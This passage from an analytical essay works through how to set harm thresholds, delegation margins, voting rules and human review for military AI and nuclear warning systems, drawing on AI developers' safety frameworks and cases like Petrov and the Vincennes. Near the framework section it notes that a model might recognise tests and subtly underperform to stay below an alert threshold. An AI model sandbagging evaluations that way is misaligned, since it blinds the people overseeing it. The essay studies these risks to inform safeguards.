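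Analysts produced the estimate in up to five steps, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). They drew a circle around the target to mark how far away the weapon could do unacceptable harm. If the circle contained no civilian building or other protected object, they stopped. Otherwise, they tried to shrink it, for example by choosing another bomb or a fuse that would detonate the bomb underground. If that failed, they estimated casualties from the floor area of the affected buildings and the number of people usually inside at that time of day. If the estimate was above the cut-off, the strike needed higher approval, unless a commander already had delegated authority.

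The method left out unpredictable passers-by, weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. It also assumed that the target had been correctly identified, although according to the instruction, most collateral damage incidents came from misidentified targets. Someone who mistakes a family's house for a headquarters will probably also misjudge who is inside. Heavy machine guns, tank cannon and other direct-fire weapons did not need an estimate.

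Some of these gaps led to civilian deaths. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there and would otherwise have refused. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, found the same weakness across the military's assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian casualties. Analysts sometimes had only seconds of video, which often could not show people indoors or under awnings. They also tended to see what they expected, and so mistook rescuers running to a bombed building for fighters. In more than half of the cases that the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was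 fired.

Asking a superior may have changed little. Gersten, by then a senior officer in the campaign against Islamic State, said that when he asked for authority to accept 15 casualties, the head of Central Command told him "100 times out of 100" to do as he saw best. The cut-off may still have prevented some strikes, since commanders may not have asked about those they expected a superior to refuse. But a superior who never refuses adds delay and very little judgement. A cut-off for each strike also does not limit the number of strikes. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, told Khan that the military had used more precise weapons to make attacks it might not have made before, rather than to reduce the risk to civilians.

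Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, told Defense Daily that nobody checked the predicted deaths against the actual ones. The Pentagon replied that statistics on any one estimation tool were generally impractical. The Pentagon dropped the cut-offs in 2018 because it had not found them "effective or useful". Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, thought they had at least made commanders consider people on the ground, and said that lower cut-offs led to fewer civilian deaths. His claim is plausible, but without reliable counts of the dead, neither he nor the Pentagon could show what the cut-offs had achieved. Any force that sets a machine's threshold by amount will have the same problem unless it investigates the results of each decision, including those the machine made alone.

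### When asking is worth the cost

Politics did much to set the American numbers. A simple calculation gives designers a better starting point. Suppose that a mistake in a particular case would do harm *H*. The machine makes a mistake with probability *m*, and a person who decides in its place does so with probability *h*. Asking the person has a cost *c*, in the same units as the harm, which covers staff time and delay. Asking is worthwhile when

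*mH* > *hH* + *c*,

which, if the machine errs more often than the person, is the same as

*H* > *c* / (*m* − *h*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. In an invented example, the machine errs in 2% of cases, the person errs in 0.5%, and consulting the person causes 0.3 units of harm. The threshold is then 0.3 / (0.02 − 0.005), or 20 units of harm. If an error would cause less harm than that, consulting the person does more harm on average than it prevents.

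Suppose the machine is defending a base, and each pause to ask gives an incoming drone a 5% chance of getting through and doing 100 units of harm. This adds 5 units to the penalty for asking, raising it to 5.3 and the threshold to about 353. The machine may now decide cases almost 18 times as grave as before, although its accuracy and the people's are unchanged. Hurrying will probably also make the people less accurate. If their error rate rises to 1.5%, the threshold reaches 1,060.

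Time pressure therefore pushes the threshold up, as it has when humans delegate to other humans. Military Times reports that in late 2015 the Pentagon let the commander in Iraq approve riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's consent. Targets could escape while he waited for approval. The Soufan Center's *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency* cites a report that found this delegation was not a major cause of the rise in civilian casualties. That is some reassurance about moving a decision from one general to another, but much weaker evidence about moving one to a machine, whose errors may be of a different kind.

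Designers can resist the pressure to raise the threshold by making it quicker and easier to ask a human, for instance by keeping an officer on duty with the relevant data already on screen. They can also decide in peacetime on a maximum threshold that holds however harmful delay becomes. Without a maximum, officers who applied the formula honestly during an attack would delegate increasingly grave decisions to the machine.

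With the first set of error rates, if a mistake would do a million units of harm, asking a person is justified unless asking does more than 15,000 units of harm. For nuclear launch, the calculation therefore usually leads to the same result as the ban by kind. It may not for a state that fears losing its missiles if it waits, because the harm from delay grows with the stakes. If delay forfeits a share *d* of *H*, the threshold becomes *c* / (*m* − *h* − *d*), and it disappears once *d* reaches *m* − *h*. In the example, asking is no longer justified once delay forfeits 1.5% of what is at stake. The kind of forces a state builds can therefore matter more than the quality of its software. Lin makes the related point that a state without missiles in silos would have no need to launch them on warning.

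### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

The formula gives no threshold once the machine errs less often than the person. If the machine's error rate is 0.1% and the person's is 0.5%, asking the person adds both burden and mistakes at every level of harm. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, raised this point with his guests, saying he would choose a Waymo driverless car over an ordinary human driver every time. He expects AI to do much intelligence and targeting work better than "your sleep-deprived 25-year-old" within five or ten years. If the case for human control rests only on accuracy, it will stop applying to each function once machines become more accurate than people at it. Several other reasons for keeping a human might still hold.

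People and machines may make different mistakes. The formula assumes that the person replaces the machine, but the system can instead be set to act only if both agree. If their errors are independent, the probability of a wrong action is then 0.001 × 0.005, or 5 in a million. This is 200 times lower than with the machine alone, even though the person is the worse judge. If the person accepts whatever the screen shows, the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. Requiring agreement also blocks some correct actions, which is tolerable for a nuclear launch that can wait, but much less so for an interceptor with ten seconds to fire. Batteries that share software can also all fail at the same time, whereas separate crews are less likely to make mistakes together.

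The machine's measured error rate may also leave out rare failures. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose that limits on risk should depend on the strength of the evidence behind an estimate as well as on likelihood and severity. Designers could apply this by using the highest error rate that the evidence allows. If a machine's measured rate is 0.1% but its true rate could be 1%, using the higher rate restores the threshold, at 0.3 / 0.005, or 60 units. But nobody has measured how well presidents judge attack warnings either, and a pessimistic figure for them could remove the threshold again. Uncertainty about both error rates is a better reason to require the machine and the president to agree before an irreversible act than to trust either one alone.

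An enemy can make the measured rate irrelevant by searching for inputs that fool the machine. Vaddi mentions the fear that adversaries could plant deepfakes or false information in systems that support nuclear decisions. McGuire replies that AI can also detect fakes, and doubts that the problem is fundamentally different for nuclear weapons. People are easy to deceive too, so a human helps against manipulation mainly when they have a source of information the enemy has not corrupted.

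Accountability does not depend on error rates. Vaddi calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision", in which a president weighs consequences at home and abroad. An error rate can measure how well a machine detects a missile in flight, but it has little meaning for the choice to kill millions of people in reply, because no similar fact settles whether a country should do so. This seems the best reason to leave the choice with an elected leader, however accurate the software becomes. Human approval does not guarantee accountability, though. Humans had approved the strikes in the records that Khan examined, but none of those records contained a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

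### Why a confidence score is a poor threshold

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, but the score doesn't measure how much harm could result. This is one problem with a rule that lets the machine act alone when its score is above, say, 95% and refers the other cases to a person. Under that rule, the machine would treat a 96% score for a drone and a 96% score for a nuclear attack alike.

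The other problem is that attacks are very rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is one in a million, which comes to a little under 1% a year. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in only 1 hour out of 10,000, or slightly less than once a year. Over 100 million hours there would be about 100 real attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is right is then

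99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%.

Engineers could easily miss this in the laboratory. If they test the same system on data in which half the cases are attacks, an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. A score based on those tests would rate an alarm as nearly certain even though it is wrong 99 times out of 100 in service. The correct figure also changes with the political situation. If a crisis raised the hourly chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. Engineers cannot measure that chance, so they cannot promise that a score of 95% means the same thing from one month to the next.

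### Acting on a warning

A 1% chance of a nuclear attack is still alarming, and it may justify doing something. Suppose that a response costs *C*, whether or not the attack is real, and would prevent a loss *L* if it is. With *p* as the probability that the attack is real, the response is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time therefore justifies any response that does less than a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. Calling more officers to their posts would easily meet that standard.

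Launching missiles is different because most of its cost arises when the warning is false. Let *B* be the benefit of launching before a real attack lands instead of afterwards, and *F* the harm of launching at a country that has not attacked. Launching is worthwhile only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*B* + *F*).

If the benefit of launching early equals the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, the warning must be more than 50% likely to be right to justify launching. If the warning is only 1% likely to be right, the benefit would have to be more than 99 times the harm. The same warning can justify one act but not another, so each act needs its own threshold.

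These rules treat the decision as happening once, but often the choice is between acting now and waiting for more information. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models that choice using the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. An imaginary navy analyst starts on 27 November 1941, just after American listeners lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. Every half-day, the analyst uses the continued radio silence to update the probabilities of where the carriers are and where they are heading, and works out how soon they could reach each target. The analyst then compares the expected loss from an alert now with that from an alert at each later time. Waiting brings new signals and postpones the burden of the alert, but it raises the chance that the carriers arrive before the defenders are ready. The model assumes that Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies,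 needed two days' notice.

At the start, the analyst puts the probability that Manila Bay is the target at about 86%, and Oahu at less than 10%. But the model sets the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert there at 0.00001. Under the simple rule, an attack probability above 1 in 100,000 would justify an alert. The full model issues the Oahu alert on 2 December, five days before the real attack, when the estimated probability of an attack there within a week is still too small to show on the study's chart.

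The date is much less certain than the reasoning, because Blum and Paté-Cornell found no documents from which to derive the costs and report that the result was most sensitive to the assumed cost of failure. They also assume that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. This may be a reasonable simplification for December 1941, when American planners thought war with Japan was inevitable. In a nuclear crisis, the attack may never come, and an alert might provoke it. If an alert had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a war as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, its cost would be at least 0.001, a hundred times the figure for Oahu. The probability of attack needed to justify the alert would rise by the same factor.

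### Requiring several judgements

A second warning can help far more than a higher score on the first. If another sensor with the same error rates but independent errors also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from about 1% to about 99%. Designers can set the threshold to require several judgements to agree before anyone acts.

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a group of states that jointly own a weapon and vote on whether to retaliate. The same mathematics applies to officers, sensors or computer programs. Each of *n* members votes to retaliate with probability *p* after a real attack and with probability *q* when there has been none. If the rule requires at least *t* votes, the probability of retaliating after a real attack is

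*R* = Σ (*n* choose *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *t* to *n*.

"*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Replacing *p* with *q* gives the probability of retaliating by mistake. Suppose that each of four members detects 90% of real attacks and reports an attack 5% of the time when there is none. If three votes are required, the probability of retaliating against a real attack is 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.9⁴, or 0.948. The table gives the results for each rule.

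| Votes needed | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.9999 | 0.185 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.996 | 0.014 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.948 | 0.00048 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.656 | 0.000006 |

Aambø tested groups of four with 14 different sets of error rates and found that requiring two votes usually worked best. Letting one member decide alone did worst, which is an uncomfortable result for countries where one leader has sole authority to launch. But his measure subtracts the chance of mistaken retaliation from the chance of correct retaliation, so it gives missed and mistaken retaliation equal weight and ignores how rare attacks are. With two votes required, and leaving out the set of rates closest to guesswork, the average chance of mistaken retaliation was about 12%, which no nuclear force could accept.

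The best voting rule depends on how the harm of a mistaken retaliation compares with that of a missed one. Suppose that the four vote only after an alarm that has a 1% chance of being right. If the two errors are equally bad, requiring three votes gives the lowest expected harm. If a mistaken retaliation is more than about six times as bad, unanimity does better. Under unanimity, however, a real attack would go unanswered about a third of the time, which could tempt an attacker. In Aambø's model, a state attacks when *R* is less than its gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss from retaliation. For a state to attack, its gain would have to be more than about 18 times that loss if three votes are required, and more than about twice the loss under unanimity. Few gains are worth twice the loss from a nuclear strike, so even unanimity would probably deter a rational attacker.

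All these figures assume that the members err independently, which Aambø himself calls "highly unlikely" because allies share intelligence and influence one another. Even a small common-cause failure invalidates them. Suppose that each member is still wrong 5% of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from a shared feed that misleads all four. The chance of mistaken retaliation under unanimity rises from 0.000006 to 0.005, about 800 times as high. With three votes required, it is 0.0054, so requiring a fourth prevents hardly any mistaken retaliation and still leaves many more real attacks unanswered.

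## Setting the margin below that point

The margin between the delegation limit and the threshold must allow for errors in the machine's estimate of harm, small acts that add up to a large one, the time a person needs to decide, and an adversary's efforts to make a serious case look minor. The weapon figures below are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

### Errors in the estimate

Suppose the threshold is 100 units of harm, and designers accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the real harm exceeds it when the machine acts alone on a case right at the machine's limit. Estimates of harm are usually wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, since misjudging how crowded a building is matters more in a large building. Designers can therefore assume a lognormal error, meaning the natural logarithm of the real harm follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. If the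 standard deviation of that curve, *σ*, is 0.8, the real harm is within a factor of about 2.2 of the estimate roughly two-thirds of the time.

A value on a bell curve is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the centre once in 1,000 times. The delegation limit is therefore

*D* = *T* / e^(3.09*σ*) = 100 / e^2.47 ≈ 8.4.

If *σ* is 1.6, the limit falls to about 0.7. The table gives the limit for other errors and other accepted chances of exceeding the threshold.

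| Error (*σ*) | Limit if designers accept 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39 | 29 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Cutting the accepted chance to a tenth lowers the limit from 8.4 to 5.1, but doubling the error lowers it by a factor of 12. An armed force that wants to delegate more would therefore gain most from better estimates. It would first have to measure its error by comparing predicted harm with actual harm. According to Garlasco, nobody did this for American casualty estimates.

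Designers should correct for bias separately. If the real harm is typically twice the estimate, they should halve the limit from 8.4 to 4.2. If they don't know about the bias and leave the limit at 8.4, the real harm will exceed the threshold in about 13 of every 1,000 cases at the limit.

Fat tails, which make extreme errors more common than a bell curve predicts, lower the limit more. With a fat-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) and the same standard deviation of 0.8, the limit falls from 8.4 to 0.9. The two curves look similar in ordinary cases, so engineers could easily choose the wrong one.

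Some errors are too large for any margin to cover. Suppose the machine misidentifies 1 target in 100, and a fifth of those mistakes do more than 100 units of harm regardless of the estimate. The chance of exceeding the threshold is then at least 2 in 1,000, even when the estimate is close to zero, so lowering the limit cannot bring it down to 1 in 1,000. The designers must either reduce misidentification or keep the decision with people.

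The error can also grow after deployment. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe the "brittleness" of modern AI, whose performance can drop quickly in conditions unlike its training data. Their examples include a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that models which advise commanders may drift in ways that operators cannot detect. If *σ* rose from 0.8 to 1.6 in a new theatre of war and nobody changed the limit of 8.4, the chance of exceeding the threshold would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 16. A limit should therefore apply only in the conditions where engineers measured the error, and the machine should start with a much lower limit elsewhere.

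### Small acts that add up

Twelve acts estimated at 8.4 units each total 100.8, so a machine that stays within its limit on every act can still pass the threshold without human approval. To prevent this, designers need a cumulative budget as well as a limit per act. The machine adds up its estimates and, when the total reaches the budget, stops acting alone until a person has reviewed what it has done.

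The budget must be below 100. With a lognormal error of 0.8, real harm averages about 1.38 times the estimate, because harm can exceed an estimate by far more than it can fall short. Nine acts at the limit would do about 105 units of harm on average. If the acts are many and small and their errors are independent, high and low errors largely cancel, and the budget can approach 100 / 1.38, or about 73. But if one fault distorts every estimate in the same way, the budget for all the acts together is 8.4, the same as for a single act. Drones that run the same software over the same town probably share most of their errors, so their budget should be near the lower figure.

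Designers also have to specify when the budget resets and which machines share it. If it resets at midnight, a machine can use one full budget just before midnight and another just after. If ten batteries each have their own budget, together they can do ten times the intended harm. It's safer to give all the machines in one operation a single budget and to reset it only after someone has checked the results.

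Adding risks together also misses the effect of some combinations. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish sources of risk that simply add up from those that compound one another and those that cascade, with one setting off the next. Disabling one of an adversary's three warning radars may do little harm, but disabling the third leaves it with none. A threshold based on the kind of act covers acts against warning systems, and nuclear alert measures need one too. Calling in crews, starting engines and moving aircraft may each be routine, but an adversary who sees all three within an hour may conclude that an attack is coming.

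### The time a person needs

A case has to reach a person early enough for them to decide. The time that the machine may spend on its own analysis is

time available − transmission − briefing − decision.

Suppose that a battery detects a drone 90 seconds before its last chance to fire. Sending the data to an officer and returning the order takes 10 seconds, and the officer needs 25 seconds to understand the situation and another 20 to decide. That leaves 35 seconds for the machine to track the drone and estimate the harm. If the machine takes 50, the officer has 30 seconds for 45 seconds' work. Any wait for a free officer also comes out of the 90 seconds.

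The same subtraction shows how little delay software can add to a nuclear decision. At the low end of Barrett and colleagues' estimate, American leaders would have eight minutes to respond to land-based missiles. A three-minute briefing and two minutes to send the order would leave the president three minutes to decide, less any time the software takes to pass on its warning.

If harm grows while the person decides, the limit must be lower too. Suppose a cyber weapon's expected harm doubles every three minutes as it spreads, and an officer needs six minutes to decide whether to stop it. The harm will quadruple in that time, so the limit has to fall from 8.4 to 2.1, unless the weapon can stop spreading while the officer decides.

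When the subtraction gives zero or less, no margin will help, and designers have to decide in advance what the system does if nobody answers in time. A nuclear system should not launch. In air defence, a commander can decide earlier, for instance by checking that no airliner is due in a set area and then allowing a battery to fire there for an hour. A human still makes the decision, but it is about a rule, and its quality depends on how well the commander forecasts the next hour.

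### An adversary who knows the limit

The calculation with *σ* treats errors as random, but an enemy can look for them on purpose. An enemy that wants a machine to kill civilians might place a command vehicle beside a shelter that looks empty from the air. Suppose the enemy has a copy of the software and tries 1,000 independent arrangements, all of which the machine would rate at exactly 8.4. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of actually causing more than 100 units of harm, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%.

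A lower limit lengthens the enemy's search but doesn't prevent it from succeeding. Limits that rest on physical facts are harder to defeat. Blanchard and colleagues list a weapon's payload size among the main sources of hazard, and geographical boundaries and limits on operating time among the technical safeguards. A weapon with a small warhead that cannot leave an empty stretch of sea can do only limited harm, whatever the enemy shows its sensors. Designers can also have the machine refer a random sample of the cases below its limit to a person. If it refers 1 in 20, an enemy who needs 12 such cases in a row to go unexamined will succeed only 54% of the time. The sample would also help engineers notice when the estimates have started to drift.

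### What a wide margin costs

A wide margin sends more cases to people. If a machine refers 20 cases an hour and each takes six minutes, the work fully occupies two people. In practice two would not be enough, because cases arrive at irregular intervals and any backlog would tend to grow. By the standard formula for queues with random arrivals and varying handling times, three people would keep the average wait to about 2 minutes 40 seconds, and four to about half a minute. Keeping one post filled day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so four posts would need at least 17.

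Poor estimates can greatly increase the number of cases that people must review. Suppose that 100 cases arrive each hour and that their estimates follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural-log units. With a limit of 8.4, the machine refers 20 cases to people. If the error doubles and the limit falls to 0.7, it refers 79, enough to occupy eight people full-time. An armed force that can't supply them will feel pressure to raise the limit just when its estimates are least reliable.

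The cheaper response is to let the officers hurry. One officer facing 20 referrals an hour has three minutes for each instead of six. If only 1 referral in 500 deserves a refusal, one will arrive about every 25 hours, after hundreds of correct approvals. Under that load, officers are likely to approve by habit. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The machine is then in effect deciding everything, despite the margin. Designers should therefore limit the number of referrals per officer and specify what the machine does at that limit, which for most offensive acts should be to wait.

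### Referral or a veto period

Inside the margin, the machine can either wait for approval or announce what it intends to do and act after a fixed time, called a veto period, unless someone stops it. The first option, full referral, puts a human in the loop, and the second puts one on the loop. They differ most when nobody responds, because the machine then acts only if it is using a veto period.

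Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 acts, of which 20 are mistakes, and officers catch 90% of the mistakes they examine. In a quiet week they examine 95% of the proposals. About three mistakes go ahead under a veto period and about two under full referral, so the choice makes little difference. In a battle they examine only 30%, and about 15 mistakes go ahead under a veto period and fewer than one under full referral. But full referral also blocks the 700 proposals that nobody has examined, nearly all of which are sound.

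A veto period is therefore defensible where failing to act is usually worse than acting wrongly, the possible harm is small or reversible, and the officer has a reliable connection and enough time. Shooting down drones over empty fields could qualify, but steps towards nuclear use don't, because the system would treat silence as consent even if an enemy had jammed the connection or destroyed the headquarters. Perimeter's timer treated silence in a similar way, although officers still had to act.

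*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) calls passive monitoring "insufficient" for supervised systems and proposes mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation. It reports no trial of the scheme and would allow more autonomy when time is short. That exception needs a firm limit, because time is shortest in the gravest nuclear cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes depending on the mission. Moving from full referral to a veto period should require a person's approval, because otherwise the machine could remove the human by changing modes.

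A rule can also stop an activity that is already under way if nobody responds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for training and testing the company's own models. If monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule suits a training run, which can resume later, but not an air defence system under attack.

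### Early warnings in AI developers' frameworks

AI developers use a similar margin for the dangerous capabilities of their models. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a critical capability level is the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by helping people with modest resources carry out a biological attack. Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than these levels because a model might otherwise reach one before the next full assessment. It calls the gap a "safety buffer" but doesn't give its size, and it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. Like the lower limit for the spreading cyber weapon, the buffer allows for growth between the warning and the response. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities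 but not the critical level.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises "appropriate safety margins" but also gives no numbers. Its clearest rule is for uncertain cases, where OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since better tools or prompting may reveal more.

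OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. It confirmed the finding 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), so the early warning was correct and gave the company time to prepare. The response also required a lot of computing power, with OpenAI estimating that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models.

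Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less definite, suggesting only that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" may be sensible for models that could automate AI research. Under a May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This created a margin, but someone still had to judge how large it should be.

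The comparison with weapons fails in several ways. A capability level describes what a model could do across many uses, whereas a delegation limit applies to one act a machine is about to take. Developers usually have weeks to respond, and they can stop, as OpenAI did when it paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. An air defence crew could not pause like that during a raid.

Crossing the threshold also has different consequences in AI development and weapons control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release, but the company can still release it. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it had reached this level, with stronger protections described in the company's *Safety overview* (2026). With weapons, a person still decides on any act above the threshold, however good the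 safeguards are. Armed forces that copied the companies' approach in full could treat the threshold as a list of precautions to complete before delegating the decision.

The problem of an adversary carries over, but here the model may be the adversary. OpenAI describes its lowest level for loss of control as including models that can recognise a test when prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to. A model that did this without instruction could stay below an alert threshold, just as an enemy can keep a case below a delegation limit.

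### Who may change the margin

Raising the delegation limit is an automation step that narrows the margin. It should be harder than lowering the limit because the two mistakes have different consequences. A limit that is too low causes delays and tires officers, which people notice within days and can correct. A limit that is too high may have no visible effect for years and then lead to an act that nobody can undo. The pressure is also mostly toward raising the limit. Officers complain about the referrals they have to handle, while the accidents that the margin prevents go unseen, so a long period without accidents can make the margin look unnecessary.

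The duty officer should be able to lower the limit at once, without giving a reason. Raising it should require new measurements of the machine's error, written reasons, and approval from someone outside the unit that handles the referrals. Raising the threshold should require the same approval. Otherwise, officials could raise the threshold from 100 to 200 and then use the wider margin to justify raising the limit.

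AI developers' frameworks provide only part of such a rule. Google may move an alert threshold after a model trips it, if Google judges that the risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level. That can be reasonable if the old threshold was badly placed, but the people who decide that the alert came too early may be the same people who find it inconvenient. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI uses the same procedure to loosen its governance framework as to tighten it. Senior staff may propose changes, the legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to two boards or board committees "for oversight". OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days after the change.

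Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Two other rules make the policy harder to loosen. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken its published safety goals merely because it failed to meet them. An armed force could adopt a stricter version of the second rule, under which a backlog of referrals would never by itself justify raising a limit.

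Competition can still weaken a strict commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 the company replaced its unilateral commitments with plans of its own and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead. The argument may be sound for a company, but two rival armed forces could each use it to justify narrowing their margins in turn, citing the other's faster machines.

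Wartime is the hardest case, because a limit that was sensible in peace may let too many drones through. Armed forces should set a separate wartime limit in advance, with its own measurements and enough staff, and specify who may switch to it and when it expires. Even lowering a limit is risky in battle, because an enemy could stage odd-looking incidents until worried officers lowered it, then attack while the officers were working through the referrals. A duty officer who lowers the limit should therefore be able to call in more staff with the same order.

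## Making sure the human really decides

A threshold and a margin send the most serious cases to a person, but an officer who approves all of them adds delay without adding protection. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare talk of a "human in the loop" with greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without evidence that the human improves its decisions. Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a machine's output.

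An officer needs four things to really make the decision. The first is enough time to examine the case. The second is evidence from a source other than the machine, since an officer who sees only the machine's summary can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. Annett and Giordano add that software already in use for intelligence and surveillance can narrow the options before any human review, so the officer should be able to see what it left out. The third is training in how the machine fails and how to operate it. The fourth is authority to refuse without penalty, because people who expect a refusal to hurt their careers will tend to approve doubtful cases.

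### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

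Petrov had several reasons for doubt. His training had led him to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He was an engineer who knew the system well, including that it had entered service in a hurry. He told the BBC in 2013 that another group of operators had registered no missiles, although the protocol required him to go by the computer. Ground radars could not settle the question yet because real missiles would have taken several more minutes to come over the horizon. Petrov said he was never certain and put the odds at 50-50.

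Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. Popular versions say he prevented a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented one, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. The Russian government had an interest in making its controls sound reliable, and much of the detail about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. At the least, he kept a false warning from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to judge it, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

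The Soviet Union was partly lucky in who was on duty. Petrov thought his colleagues, career soldiers without his civilian education, might have reported an attack. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for gaps in the log. He said he could not have filled it in with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Any officer who heard about the reprimand could conclude that it was safer to pass the next warning on.

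### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas about seven minutes earlier, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew thought it was an F-14 fighter, and some of them reported it was descending towards the ship.

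Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim. The recorded data were correct, but Aegis did not label the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had to work that out. One operator also picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on small screens during a battle. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack led the crew to distort the data.

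The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and had concluded that it was not a threat, but his judgement played no part in the decision to fire. The captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his period in command, which makes an uncomfortable comparison with Petrov's career.

A rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved 290 people. In 1983, software that passed satellite warnings straight to Soviet leaders would have sent them a false report of nuclear attack. Designers therefore can't assume that either the human or the machine is safer. Experiments are needed to measure how often people correct a machine and how often they wrongly overrule it, because two famous cases can't show this.

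### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from partly hidden images.

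After each first answer, most participants received advice from a supposed teammate and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Participants in a control condition received no advice and could not change their answer.

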